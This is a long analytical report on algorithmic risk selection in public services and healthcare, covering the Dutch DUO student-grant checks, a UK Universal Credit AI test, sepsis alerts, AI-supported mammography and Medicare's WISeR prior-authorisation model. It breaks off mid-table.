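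There are good reasons to treat selection differently. An agency cannot hold a hearing before every inspection, and a warning would give people time to hide evidence. A short check is also a small burden for an honest person. These reasons are weaker when checks are intrusive and repeatedly fall on the same kind of people, as they did in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, and some students claim it while secretly living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) looked for them in four steps. The education minister described these to parliament in a letter, Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (November 2024):

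1. Software gave every recipient risk points for their age, type of education and distance from their parents.
2. DUO staff went through the resulting list and chose whom to visit.
3. A private firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours, and wrote a report.
4. DUO read the report and decided whether the student had been entitled to the larger grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

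The software used simple rules rather than AI, and it used no data on students' origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that scores ran from 0 to 180 and that 60 or more counted as high risk. Younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents scored higher.

Staff started with the highest scores in each municipality. According to an earlier letter, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (March 2024), they left out students in student houses and care institutions. Reasons for a visit included a crowded address, living with relatives and living close to one's parents. Distance from parents was already part of the score, so it counted twice. Living with relatives counted against students even though the law allows students who do so the larger grant.

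Students could formally object only after the fourth step. About 12,000 students had a visit that led to no penalty, so they never received a decision to dispute.

### Who got the visits

DUO commissioned the foundation Algorithm Audit to examine the checks. The national statistics office supplied grouped data on students' origins for the foundation's follow-up report, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (Algorithm Audit, 2024). The table compares 2014 figures for students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin.

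| Outcome | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 |
| Staff select the student for a visit | 6.2 |
| The same, among students with high-risk scores | 5.5 |
| The same, among students with low-risk scores | 1.8 |
| A visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 |

Most of the gap arose after the software had finished, during the human review in which DUO employees looked at each case before sending an inspector. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and pointed to the work instructions as a possible cause. For example, a rule against inspecting student houses favours the students who live in them, even if that was not the intention.

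The score itself was skewed because its criteria acted as proxies for students' origin. Holstege and colleagues showed this with a method that needs no data on ethnicity. It uses only the characteristics in the score to sort students into clusters that the algorithm treats differently. The share of students rated high risk was 50% in the highest-risk cluster and 3% in the lowest. The researchers used the grouped origin data to estimate that 41% of students in the highest-risk cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the lowest. An agency that may not collect ethnic data could use such a method to find groups worth investigating, though people would still have to judge whether the difference amounts to discrimination.

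DUO could have found the problem much earlier. The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not. Algorithm Audit's first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found no evidence that DUO had considered indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

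### What it cost to undo the checks

In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The minister stopped the risk-based checks at once, and the government apologised in March 2024.

The way DUO had selected students later led a court and the government to overturn its decisions. In October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a student's home visit because it had chosen the student through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. Two weeks later, the government announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand from these checks since 2012, for about 10,000 students. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that, on the same day, the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that DUO had broken the GDPR.

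In April 2026, the government also accepted liability for the harm. Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out the offers:

| Group | Number of students | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited and penalised | about 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited, no penalty | about 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited in pilots, 2009–2012 | up to 4,000 | One of the fixed amounts, if they come forward |

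The €500 is for a visit that led to no decision, so the government now accepts that selection alone can harm people. Robodebt's victims had to register for their settlement, but DUO will contact the first two groups itself. It cannot do this for the pilot group because it doesn't know exactly who was included.

Reversing the decisions will cost about €47 million, plus about €14 million for administration. The damages scheme will cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration. Administration will therefore account for roughly €54 million of the €141 million total. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubt that it can be objective. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

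Some of the money will go to students who did cheat. The government accepts this because it can no longer prove who they were.

### How checking a group makes it look worse

Selective inspections also distort the data that an agency uses to choose its next inspections. Suppose two areas, North and South, each have 10,000 students, and 5% of the students in each area misuse the grant. The agency makes 1,000 inspections a year and happens to start with more of them in North. Each year it moves 100 inspections to the area where it found more misuse.

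| Year | Inspections in North | Inspections in South | Cases found in North | Cases found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

After five years, the files hold 200 cases from North and 50 from South. A model trained on these files would rate students in North as four times as risky as those in South, although the areas are identical. Comparing cases per inspection would help, but by year 5 there are no inspections in South. This comparison can also mislead if inspectors visit any student in one area but only the students who seem most suspicious in the other.

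A random sample avoids both problems. If the agency picks 200 of its yearly inspections at random from all 20,000 students, about 100 will be in each area, and they will find about five cases per area. Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since it could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. After five years, the agency would have about 25 cases from 500 random inspections in each area. The range would narrow to about 3% to 7%, and the agency would have little reason to keep treating North as riskier.

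DUO took random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they covered only 387 and 293 students. The misuse rates were 3.6% and 3.8%, or about 14 and 11 cases. Based on Holstege and colleagues' estimates, about a fifth of grant recipients had a non-European background, so the 2014 sample would have included about 75 such students and, at the average misuse rate, two or three cases among them. Algorithm Audit could not tell from these samples whether this group misused the grant more often than others. It found that the samples did not consistently support using age or type of education in the score. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances.

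However, random checks find less misuse and disturb more students who have done nothing wrong. DUO's targeted process found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014, nearly 11 times the rate in the random sample. If those rates held, 100 targeted visits would find 39 cases and disturb 61 students unnecessarily, while 100 random visits would find about four cases and disturb 96. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the targeted rate may be too high because it counts cases in which DUO concluded that there was misuse. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that DUO sometimes needed only a few conversations with neighbours to withdraw a grant, and that it lost a quarter of the cases students took to court.

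For this reason, the minister adopted random checks in 2023 only as a temporary measure and wanted a better risk-based system. A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism disagrees, and in June 2026 it advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, as Cursor's *State Commission* reported. The commission argues that officials often treat profiling as a technical choice, and that it repeatedly hits the same groups. The second point is a strong objection when several agencies use similar criteria, because each agency may find its own profile acceptable without seeing how many visits one family receives in total. A compromise would be to keep some targeting but reserve a fixed share of visits for a random sample large enough to test the targeting.

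### When inspectors ignore the ranking

Inspectors often know things that a ranking leaves out, such as a change of owner or a complaint that arrived this morning. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) examines how inspectors use their freedom to depart from a ranking. It evaluates a pilot in which a city's inspections department tried two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect, one much simpler than the other.

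Both algorithms were substantially better at predicting which restaurants would have violations, so even simple data helped. But the department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors used their authority to override the recommendations. They did so partly to serve the department's other goals, but the researchers found no improvement in outcomes to make up for the lost accuracy. Of the 55 departments interviewed, some had tried using data to set priorities, but all left inspectors considerable authority.

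This differs from the Colorado child protection trial, where workers often departed from the scores and children did better. One possible reason is that the child protection teams could compare each score with a detailed new allegation, while an inspector choosing among restaurants may know little about any of them that day. The inspectors' other goals may also have been worthwhile, since a short route saves time and a restaurant nobody has visited for two years may deserve a check even if its predicted risk is low.

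A department could build such goals into the ranking, then ask inspectors to record a reason when they skip a restaurant. It would also need to inspect a random selection of the skipped restaurants to learn whether the inspectors were right. At DUO, a similar record could have shown managers that staff were adding to the disparity in the scores.

### What people want in order to contest

Students had trouble finding out why DUO had chosen them. DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) describes a student who successfully fought a demand for €10,000. DUO had sent its accusing email to 29 other students as well, and he noticed that most of them had an ethnic minority background only because he could see their names. His lawyer argued that the list of recipients revealed ethnic profiling and asked for the risk profile, but received no reply.

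The ordinary objection procedure could not have revealed the bias in whom DUO chose to check, because it dealt only with whether a student lived at an address. Between 79% and 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background, but DUO upheld objections equally often whatever a student's origin.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) held 21 interviews with people who had rented out their own homes. The interviewees imagined being flagged by a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. When someone reported an address, a model would estimate the probability that the home was an illegal rental. The interviewees explained what they would contest, how they would do it, and what help and information they would need.

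They wanted three kinds of help:

- **Making sense of the result.** Written information was not enough for them. They wanted to discuss it with officials and with outsiders such as legal advisers.
- **Making the challenge.** They wanted support from the city and from other people whom the system had flagged.
- **Finding out who was responsible.** They wanted to see how the organisation worked behind the system and to have someone answer for the result.

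The wish for contact with others affected matters especially in inspections, because a single person cannot tell that an agency is visiting one group more often. A city could not release the names of everyone it had flagged, but it could publish figures on whom it visits, or refer people to a tenants' association or student union that collects cases.

The conversations would need few staff. If a city flagged 1,000 addresses a year and an official spent half an hour talking with each household, this would take 500 hours a year, less than a third of one full-time job. Reopening cases afterwards would take longer.

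Amsterdam had not put the system into use, so none of the participants had been accused on the basis of its output. People with a home to rent out are also likely to have more money and confidence than many welfare claimants, who may need more help than these interviews suggest.

### What algorithm registers leave out

Amsterdam's plan for the holiday-rental system was public because the city lists its algorithms in an online register. Several Dutch cities have such registers, and there is also a national one. They are meant to let citizens, their advocates and journalists monitor the government.

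*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one city's register with eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups. The test used the entry for Avola, a tool that applies welfare eligibility rules and advises caseworkers. The entry lists the datasets, the laws behind the rules and the complaints procedure. It also explains the caseworker's role and notes that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

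The participants then mapped how the tool, the caseworkers and their supervisors fit together. They found hazards they could not have identified from the entry alone, including wrongful denial of benefits, a gradual decline in the tool's performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. For example, an entry can name a complaints procedure without showing whether complaints get wrong decisions changed.

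Eight participants cannot represent everyone who might use a register, and the group included neither welfare applicants nor Avola's developers. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform. They also describe research suggesting that registers can help inside an organisation, because staff have to list their algorithms and consider the risks.

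Outsiders may learn little from a list of criteria. Anyone could have read that DUO's profile used distance from parents, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the risk of bias from its criteria. For inspection systems, a more useful entry would also give how many people the agency flagged, visited and cleared, broken down by group where the law allows. It should also include the results of random checks for comparison.

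### The Universal Credit test

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. The department says the model will only help choose cases and staff will make all the decisions.

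On 9 October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as age, disability or race. The department replied on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures he asked for.

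This is compatible with the test because checking whether a claim is correct is not officially a fraud investigation. The distinction may mean little to a claimant who has to find bank statements and worries about losing their rent money. It also lets the department answer a question about AI and fraud without mentioning a model that selects claims to check.

The department has used machine learning on Universal Credit before, to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments for new claimants. DWP told parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that this model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. It had flagged about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, so the average saving per rejected request was at most about £700. Judging the model also requires knowing how many flagged requests staff approved, because those claimants may have waited longer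 for money they urgently needed.

Some evidence suggests that the advances model treated groups differently. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the department had released under freedom of information law. The model had selected people at different rates by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the analysis had not covered race or sex. These differences do not prove discrimination, because fraud rates may differ between groups. The department regarded its staff's final decision as a safeguard.

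The Public Accounts Committee criticised the department's use of machine learning the following month. The department replied that this use was defensible and nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. In its report, the committee also noted that claimants had received £4 billion less than they were entitled to, while the department had overpaid £9.5 billion. A model that detects only overpayments would not help claimants who are owed money.

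Critics of the new test worry about bias, secrecy and the stress of a review. Having a person make the final decision does not resolve these concerns, because the claimant has already been through the review by then. People also made every decision at DUO, and the disparity grew most when they chose whom to visit.

The department is better placed than DUO was to test for bias. Its yearly estimates of fraud and error come from checks on a random sample of claims. It could run the model on those claims and count, for each group, how often the model would select people whose claims are correct. Where the department lacks data on a characteristic such as ethnicity, it could ask the claimants in the sample to provide that information voluntarily. Publishing the results before extending the test would give MPs the kind of figures Spencer asked for.

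## Hospitals: sepsis alerts and AI-supported mammography

Hospitals also use algorithms to choose whom to check. Whether this saves work depends largely on how much checking staff did before. A sepsis alert adds another patient check to a nurse's existing work. In a Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists had far less reading to do because AI selected the mammograms (breast X-rays) that needed two readers, and one radiologist read each of the others.

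### How a patient's record becomes an alert

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early signs such as a fever and a fast pulse have many other causes.

The most widely studied prediction model comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from facts in a patient's record, such as age, test results and medication. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, like the child protection scores.

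Staff then have to act on the alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in two emergency departments in San Diego, which use a different model called COMPOSER. The nurse chooses a response, such as "No Infection Suspected", treatment already under way, or "Will Notify MD Immediately". If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, staff take blood cultures, give antibiotics and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are failing. They repeat the lactate test if the level is high and give fluids if blood pressure is low. Most of these steps have a deadline of three or six hours.

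### The 2021 test of Epic's model

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the first version of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these cases, although it raised alerts for 6,971 patients.

Its *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was therefore 33%. Its *specificity*, the share of other patients it correctly left alone, was 83%. For every 1,000 patients, this means:

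- 70 have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, or about 23, and misses 47
- 930 do not have sepsis, and the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 158
- 23 of the 181 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 13%

Even the correct alerts often came too late to help. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

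Epic had reported much better results, with an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so a coin toss would give 0.5. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model developed this way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Later research supported this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

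According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That point is fair if staff still took the alerts seriously after so many false ones. The threshold argument is weaker, because the researchers' threshold was within Epic's recommended range and the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed more at a higher one.

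### What the new version improved

Epic had started work on a replacement before the study came out, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that Epic adopted an international definition of sepsis for the new model. The model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

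Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The figures below are their results scaled to 1,000 patients.

| Health system | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
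|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 165 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 109 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 43 | 20% |

The new version did better at every hospital studied. On the same patients, the old version had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14%. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

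The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before staff had the blood count result the model needs. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

Each row counts a patient once, but a model that recalculates every 15 minutes can flag the same patient repeatedly. Counting every score above the threshold, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. They recommend muting repeat alerts for some time after the first. However, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that muting can make the model less accurate. They tested an untuned version of the model at three Boston-area hospitals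 without showing staff the scores. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts caused later correct ones to be muted. Hospitals should therefore test the muting rule together with the model.

The San Diego study examined whether sepsis alerts saved lives, which Wong and colleagues did not, and its results are encouraging. In the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. That is about 22 fewer deaths, though the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 40. Nurses received about 1,175 alerts in that time, so if the alerts caused the whole improvement, they prevented one death for every 53 alerts.

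That would be a good use of nurses' time, especially as each nurse had fewer than two alerts a month. But the study had no control group from the same period, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also did not cover patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard process or to one supported by AI.

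In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or higher, but radiologists had to finish their own reading before displaying the marks. If the score was in the top 1%, they had to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

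Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening had not detected and that doctors diagnosed before the next round (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
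| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found the same reduction in workload. The difference in interval cancers may be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that they did not become much more common. The results are compatible with an increase of up to 18%, just under the 20% limit set in advance.

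The trial counted readings but did not measure how long they took. Radiologists may spend longer on a scan when no colleague will check it, but each reading would have to take about 79% longer to cancel out the saving. Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

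Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme found more cancers with AI while radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of about 463,000 women, cancer detection also rose without an increase in recalls.

### Why one tool saves work and the other adds it

The mammography software's flags are no more reliable than sepsis alerts. The developers calibrated it to flag about a tenth of scans with its top score, which would be roughly 5,300 women in the AI group. Even if all 338 cancers were among them, only about 6% of the flags would have been right, roughly half the rate for Epic's old sepsis model. But a wrong flag only meant that a second radiologist read the scan, which would have happened without AI anyway. The software saved work on the other nine-tenths of scans, which no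 longer needed a second reading.

Sepsis alerts do not save work in this way, because nobody was checking every patient every 15 minutes before. Staff still have to watch patients the model does not flag, since it misses so many cases. Mammography software can also add work if a hospital uses it differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists still read every scan, and a scan with a high AI score goes to a meeting even if neither radiologist was concerned.

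Detecting sepsis also differs from reading mammograms. A mammogram shows the same thing whether or not a doctor suspects cancer, but the patient record used for sepsis alerts changes as soon as a doctor orders a test. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, whereas a biopsy can confirm cancer. Radiologists read scans in sessions set aside for this, while an emergency nurse has to interrupt other work to respond to an alert. Duke University Hospital sent its sepsis alerts to rapid response nurses because frontline staff already had too many alerts, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

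The Swedish trial also had a fallback for scans the software failed to analyse. Two radiologists read all 342 of them in the usual way. A hospital that cuts its radiology staff by 44% could struggle to do this during a long outage.

### When the AI is wrong

Using one radiologist is safe only if that person notices the software's mistakes. Recent experiments suggest that clinicians often don't, although their overall results improve.

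*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung cases with and without AI software. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of these the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. The pathologist had also been wrong without the software in 81 of those 93 readings, but had been right without it in the other 12.

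The software misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%), so the overall harm was small, but this was because the software was rarely wrong. Pathologists had reached the right answer unaided in at most 39 of the 120 cases where it was wrong, so it misled them in at least 31% of the cases where they could have corrected it. If the software's accuracy dropped, for example because a laboratory changed its scanner, the pathologists would catch only some of the additional errors.

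*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common but seemed to make its effects worse. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had learned about AI's weaknesses.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice, as caseworkers did with the food assistance chatbot. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Newer, better models would not necessarily solve this problem, since the doctors already had access to better answers than their own.

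In Sweden, radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's marks, which is a sensible protection against automation bias. The protection was incomplete because they could see the overall risk score from the start. A low score might have made some of them less careful, though any such effect was too small to produce a clear rise in interval cancers.

### Whether routine use erodes skill

Even clinicians who can correct a tool today may lose that ability through disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that doctors in one study found precancerous growths in the bowel in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

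In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
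| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's unassisted performance. For the experienced doctors, a relative decline as large as the one in the earlier study was just outside the range compatible with the results. However, most of the doctors used AI for only about 100 colonoscopies, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of using it every day for years. Hospitals could check for a decline by having staff do some sessions without AI and comparing the results over time. These sessions would also give staff practice for an outage.

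### Who answers for harm

American courts generally judge malpractice by what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same situation. A doctor who gives a wrong treatment cannot rely on the software's recommendation as a complete defence. A nurse who examined a patient and had good reason to dismiss an alert was not negligent just because the alert turned out to be right. Dismissing an alert from Epic's old model was correct for about 87% of flagged patients, but dismissing one without looking at the patient is much harder to defend. As in child protection, an ignored warning stays on the record, which gives staff a reason to follow even alerts they doubt.

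The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for example if it chose a threshold without testing it or sent alerts to a ward with too few nurses to respond. Suing the vendor is harder, because US courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and the patient would have to show that the software contributed to the harm even though a clinician made the decision. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

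### What US rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images, including mammography AI, as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. In 2022, the FDA said in guidance that software that raises sepsis alerts did not qualify for this exemption. Yet the agency did not authorise its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis, until April 2024. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's model for years. The FDA relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026, so hospitals should ask vendors how the rules apply to each product.

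A tool's legal status also affects incident reporting. Hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the manufacturer. This duty does not apply to software that is not legally a device.

Federal anti-discrimination rules cover tools whether or not they are medical devices. A 2024 rule requires healthcare providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from 1 May 2025, to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Tuttle and colleagues' results show why a hospital should check a tool's performance in each group. Epic's new model performed similarly across racial groups, but it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, compared with 67% in those over 69. The estimate for the younger group is imprecise because it is based on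 54 cases.

State laws mostly concern what patients are told, apart from those that restrict insurers' use of AI. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI in treatment by the time they provide the treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2025, California has required clinical messages written by generative AI to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. A sepsis score shown only to a nurse would not fall under the California law.

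### What checking the tool costs

Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them on their own patients. Validation costs money, but it may cost less than responding to bad alerts. Suppose a hospital has 40,000 admissions a year and its sepsis model flags 18% of them, the rate in the 2021 study. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Task | Work involved | Hours |
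|---|---|---|
| Responding to alerts, yearly | 7,200 alerts at 10 minutes each | 1,200 |
| Validation, once | 200 hours of data analysis; two clinicians each review 300 records at 20 minutes each | 400 |
| Monitoring, yearly | Four checks of 40 hours | 160 |
| Incident reviews, yearly | 20 reviews of six hours | 120 |

At $100 an hour, validation, monitoring and incident reviews would cost $68,000 in the first year and $28,000 a year after that. Responding to alerts would cost $120,000 a year. About 87% of the alerts are false, and they take up 1,044 hours a year. The checks would pay for themselves in the first year if they led to changes that cut false alerts by 65%, and in later years if false alerts stayed 27% below their original level.

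A hospital a tenth of this size would spend only about 104 hours a year on false alerts, but validation would take nearly as long as at the larger hospital. Small hospitals could share the validation work by pooling their analysis, though they would still need some local data because performance varies so much between sites.

Incident reports alone will not reveal most of a tool's failures. When a sepsis model misses a patient, there is no alert to report. If a radiologist and the software both miss a woman's cancer, she gets a normal result and has no reason to question it. The hospital has to find these cases itself, by looking up the earlier scores of every patient who developed sepsis and matching screening records against later cancer diagnoses.

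## Medicare: AI review of requests for treatment

A patient and a doctor who agree on a treatment may still have to wait for the patient's insurer to check the request and agree to pay. This requirement, called *prior authorisation*, can stop useless or fraudulent treatment. But the insurer's reviewer sees only documents, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can go and look at the patient.

Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each treatment. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers to cover their members. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that private plans use prior authorisation routinely and traditional Medicare rarely does. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which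 runs Medicare, extended the use of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Technology companies use AI to help review the prior authorisation requests.

### What WISeR covers

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* lists 13 services for 2026, plus skin substitutes for chronic wounds in some states. The list includes steroid injections for back pain, several nerve stimulators, neck fusion and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS left out emergency care and treatments available only to hospital inpatients.

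The launch was quick. CMS announced the model on 1 July 2025, gave companies until 25 July to apply, and named the six contractors in November. The contractors began taking requests on 5 January 2026 for treatment from 15 January onward. The model is due to run until the end of 2031.

CMS had reasons to try this. Traditional Medicare pays doctors more if they provide more services, and it spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, according to an estimate in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). Medicare already required approval for a few services. Its half-yearly spending on five of them, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. When it required approval for regular ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency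 visits, hospital stays or deaths.

Congress has come close to stopping WISeR. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the model to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A House committee had approved a ban on funding for WISeR in June, but that bill stalled. WISeR is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

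### One request, step by step

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that when he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval. He had to come back about a month later, so he spent a total of ten hours on the road for one injection. His clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, but he hasn't gone.

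A request like his can go through these steps:

| Step | Who spends the time | What the patient waits for |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic sends a form, visit notes, test results and treatment history | Clinic staff, and the patient if the file needs another visit | The clinic to complete the file |
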